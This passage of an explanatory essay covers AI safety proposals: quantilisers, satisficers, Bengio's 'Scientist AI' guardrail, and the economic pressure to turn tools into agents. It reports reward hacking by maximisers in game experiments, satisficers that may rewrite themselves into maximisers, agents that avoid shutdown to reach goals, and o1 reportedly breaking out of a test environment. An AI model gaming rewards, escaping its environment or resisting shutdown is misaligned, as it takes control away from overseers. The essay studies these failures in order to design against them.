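The guarantee also requires that the hidden part of an action's value is never a large benefit. Suppose staying in the office has hidden advantages worth 10, perhaps because Ruth's pension depends on it, and the academy does hidden harm of 600. Under the advisers' choices, the average hidden loss is zero, because 60% of 10 equals 1% of 600. But the quantiliser never recommends the office and recommends the academy 5% of the time, so its average hidden loss is 30. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only copying the trusted distribution exactly gives any guarantee. If hidden harm is limited, the best guarantee comes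 from either copying the distribution or choosing the action with the highest estimate. If no estimate could be more than 1 too high, for example, recommending the academy would guarantee Ruth at least 7.

*When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same theory, suggests that a fully general, autonomous task probably belongs to the unlimited case, because its side effects could be very good or very bad. For narrower tasks, it leaves the question to experiments.

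Risk also accumulates with repeated use. A one-in-10,000 chance of disaster per choice becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent choices, whereas copying the trusted distribution would have kept it to about 1%. If a disaster takes several steps, the increases in probability at each step multiply. For example, a disaster might need two actions in a row, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance under the trusted distribution. A quantiliser that uses the top 1% at each step could make each action 100 times as likely, raising the chance of both from one in a million to one in a hundred. *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the same warning about correlated episodes, such as successive days of trading.

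A designer can restore the limit by quantilising once over complete plans instead of separately at each step. The whole plan then becomes at most 100 times as likely, but the system has much less freedom to improve on what people would do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions in another way, generalising a version for repeated games with independent costs.

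Carey tested quantilisers in three computer games, using recordings of people playing them. In each game, the reward given to the program differed from what the designer wanted:

- In a driving game, the car had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for being far to the right. A program trained to maximise the reward stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In a hopping game, the figure had to travel forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards. The maximiser made it fall over.
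- In pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

The quantilisers learned to imitate the recordings with the highest reward. In all three games, they did better than the maximisers at what the designer wanted. Only the hopping quantiliser that used the top 1% did much better than imitating all the recordings, and in the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the results don't follow it closely. The programs learned from only a sample of human play and imitated it imperfectly, and Carey ran just five trials of each. The experiments support quantilising over maximising a faulty reward, but give little reason to prefer it to plain imitation.

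Quantilization is easy to approximate. A developer can draw 100 suggestions from a language model that has learned only to predict human text, and use the one with the highest estimate. Any suggestion is then at most 100 times as likely as it was under the model. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends a similar method, provided the model predicts the trusted distribution correctly.

### Do satisficing machines turn into maximisers?

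Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a machine that can rewrite itself isn't safe even if it accepts anything good enough, a rule that looks like a simpler way to keep it from going to extremes. Suppose a machine accepts any option with at least nine expected paperclips. It could work out a detailed plan for making them, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self, which would expect at least as many paperclips. The machine may well choose the second option if rewriting itself is easier than planning.

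A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, who is satisfied with an expected nine paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, so she expects nine.

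Other readers replied that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, since she could plan to refuse the first offer. This is right, but that is the strategy a maximiser would follow. Another objection was that a machine already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong accepted that it might be indifferent, but answered that it could still become a maximiser.

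Some readers thought the fault lay in setting a threshold for expected utility. A machine designed to reach an expected nine paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. If the designer caps the utility itself, so that paperclips above nine are worth nothing, the gamble becomes almost worthless. But that machine still maximises the capped utility, and it might use enormous resources to make sure that it has nine.

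The argument therefore shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, which is weaker than the title's claim but still a serious defect in a safety measure. The careers program had the same defect when it accepted the academy, because a threshold excludes bad estimates but not extreme options. A satisficer could also build a maximiser to do its work, and that maximiser might carry on after the satisficer was satisfied.

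In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considered machines that must keep expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. Such a machine can't just maximise, but it can mix an extreme policy with a useless one. If the careers program had to give Ruth an expected 5, it could toss a coin to choose between the academy, valued at 8, and the office, valued at 2. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a later research project on systems that aim for a target value.

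Quantilisation gives a better answer to the worry about delegation. MIRI explains that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't a good way to quantilise. If handing the job to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantiliser will rarely do it, even if it has very high estimated utility.

### An AI system that only explains

All of these rules limit a system that picks actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building powerful AI that doesn't pick actions. They worry that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off, and that nobody yet knows how to give a very capable agent safe goals.

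Bengio and colleagues' "Scientist AI" would have two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would learn by explaining observations, without rewards for its effects on the world. For questions where the answer might influence the result, such as who will win an election, people could ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues argue that the training task has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to correct probabilities. They fear that with current methods, more computing power makes misaligned and deceptive behaviour more likely. But their guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and a real system would have to approximate.

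Such a system could serve as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was above a limit set by people. This resembles the pessimistic rule, except that the guardrail doesn't choose between the actions it allows. If an agent proposed to pay Ruth's savings to the academy, and the guardrail estimated a 30% chance of serious loss, it would block the payment under any sensible limit. The limit has to account for repetition here too, because an agent that took 1,000 actions, each with a 1% chance of harm, would cause harm ten times on average.

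Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn their system into an agent just by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and reporting back what happened. The design is meant to prevent accidents, and they expect it to need technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent misuse.

In 2016, long before this proposal, Yudkowsky listed ways such "advanced nonagents" might fail. Limiting a program to text doesn't help if it chooses its text for the effects on its readers, as in the calculation about Ruth. A program that learns by imitating people might have to reproduce their planning. Gwern thought a related worry was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

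The doubt most directly relevant to Scientist AI is that a program that only outputs probabilities must still decide what to think about next, and Yudkowsky suggests that it may be unable to do this well unless it chooses thoughts for their consequences. If it doesn't choose them this way, it might be safe but useless, "much like a rock". But choosing thoughts for their consequences needn't give a program goals in the world. Using Russell and Wefald's value of computation, a program can compare two calculations by how much each would improve its answer, without comparing what people will do with the answer. This distinction is harder to maintain if the program can order new experiments or obtain more computers, since those improve its answers by changing the world.

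### The pressure to turn tools into agents

People may also pass over a safe adviser for something more convenient. *Tools want to become agents* (2014), another of Armstrong's posts, points out that a program asked for the best plan must consider all its owner's resources, including the program itself. The best plan for Ruth might be to let the careers program apply to colleges on her behalf. This can be a good suggestion even if the program doesn't want to do it, and Ruth might well agree.

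Gwern expects such choices to be common, for economic reasons. People want to reach a destination, and directions are only a means of getting there. Having a person approve each step also slows things down: if approvals take half the total time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The person may also stop adding much. Gwern reports that in contests where people played chess with computer help, the human partners were useful at first, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

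Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult should learn more from the same resources. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse, since an agent can always decline to act, and then it is as good as a tool.

The economic prediction fits the coding agents of 2026. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run commands and change files rather than only advising a programmer what to type. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against building superhuman AI, also says that companies make agents because their users want them, but it gives no figures for how many people use them. Coding may also be an unusually favourable case, because an agent can test the code it writes.

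The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. In the experiments on planning by AI agents, some agents gained from choosing their own next steps, but others did worse than they would have under a simple fixed rule. Gwern's proof assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act, and the agents that did worse apparently lacked that experience.

Agents have also acted in ways nobody asked for. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that OpenAI's 2024 model o1 broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Such cases make a guardrail more attractive without making people less keen to use agents. Tools also do harm. Residents of Los Angeles and other cities have complained that route-finding apps make traffic worse because so many drivers follow the same advice.

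Gwern's argument about delay is strongest when a person has to approve everything. Suppose the careers program needs 50 steps to get Ruth onto an apprenticeship, mostly looking up dates and filling in forms, and she needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take her an hour and forty minutes. If she checks only the payment and the contract, she spends four minutes and still controls the two steps she couldn't easily undo.
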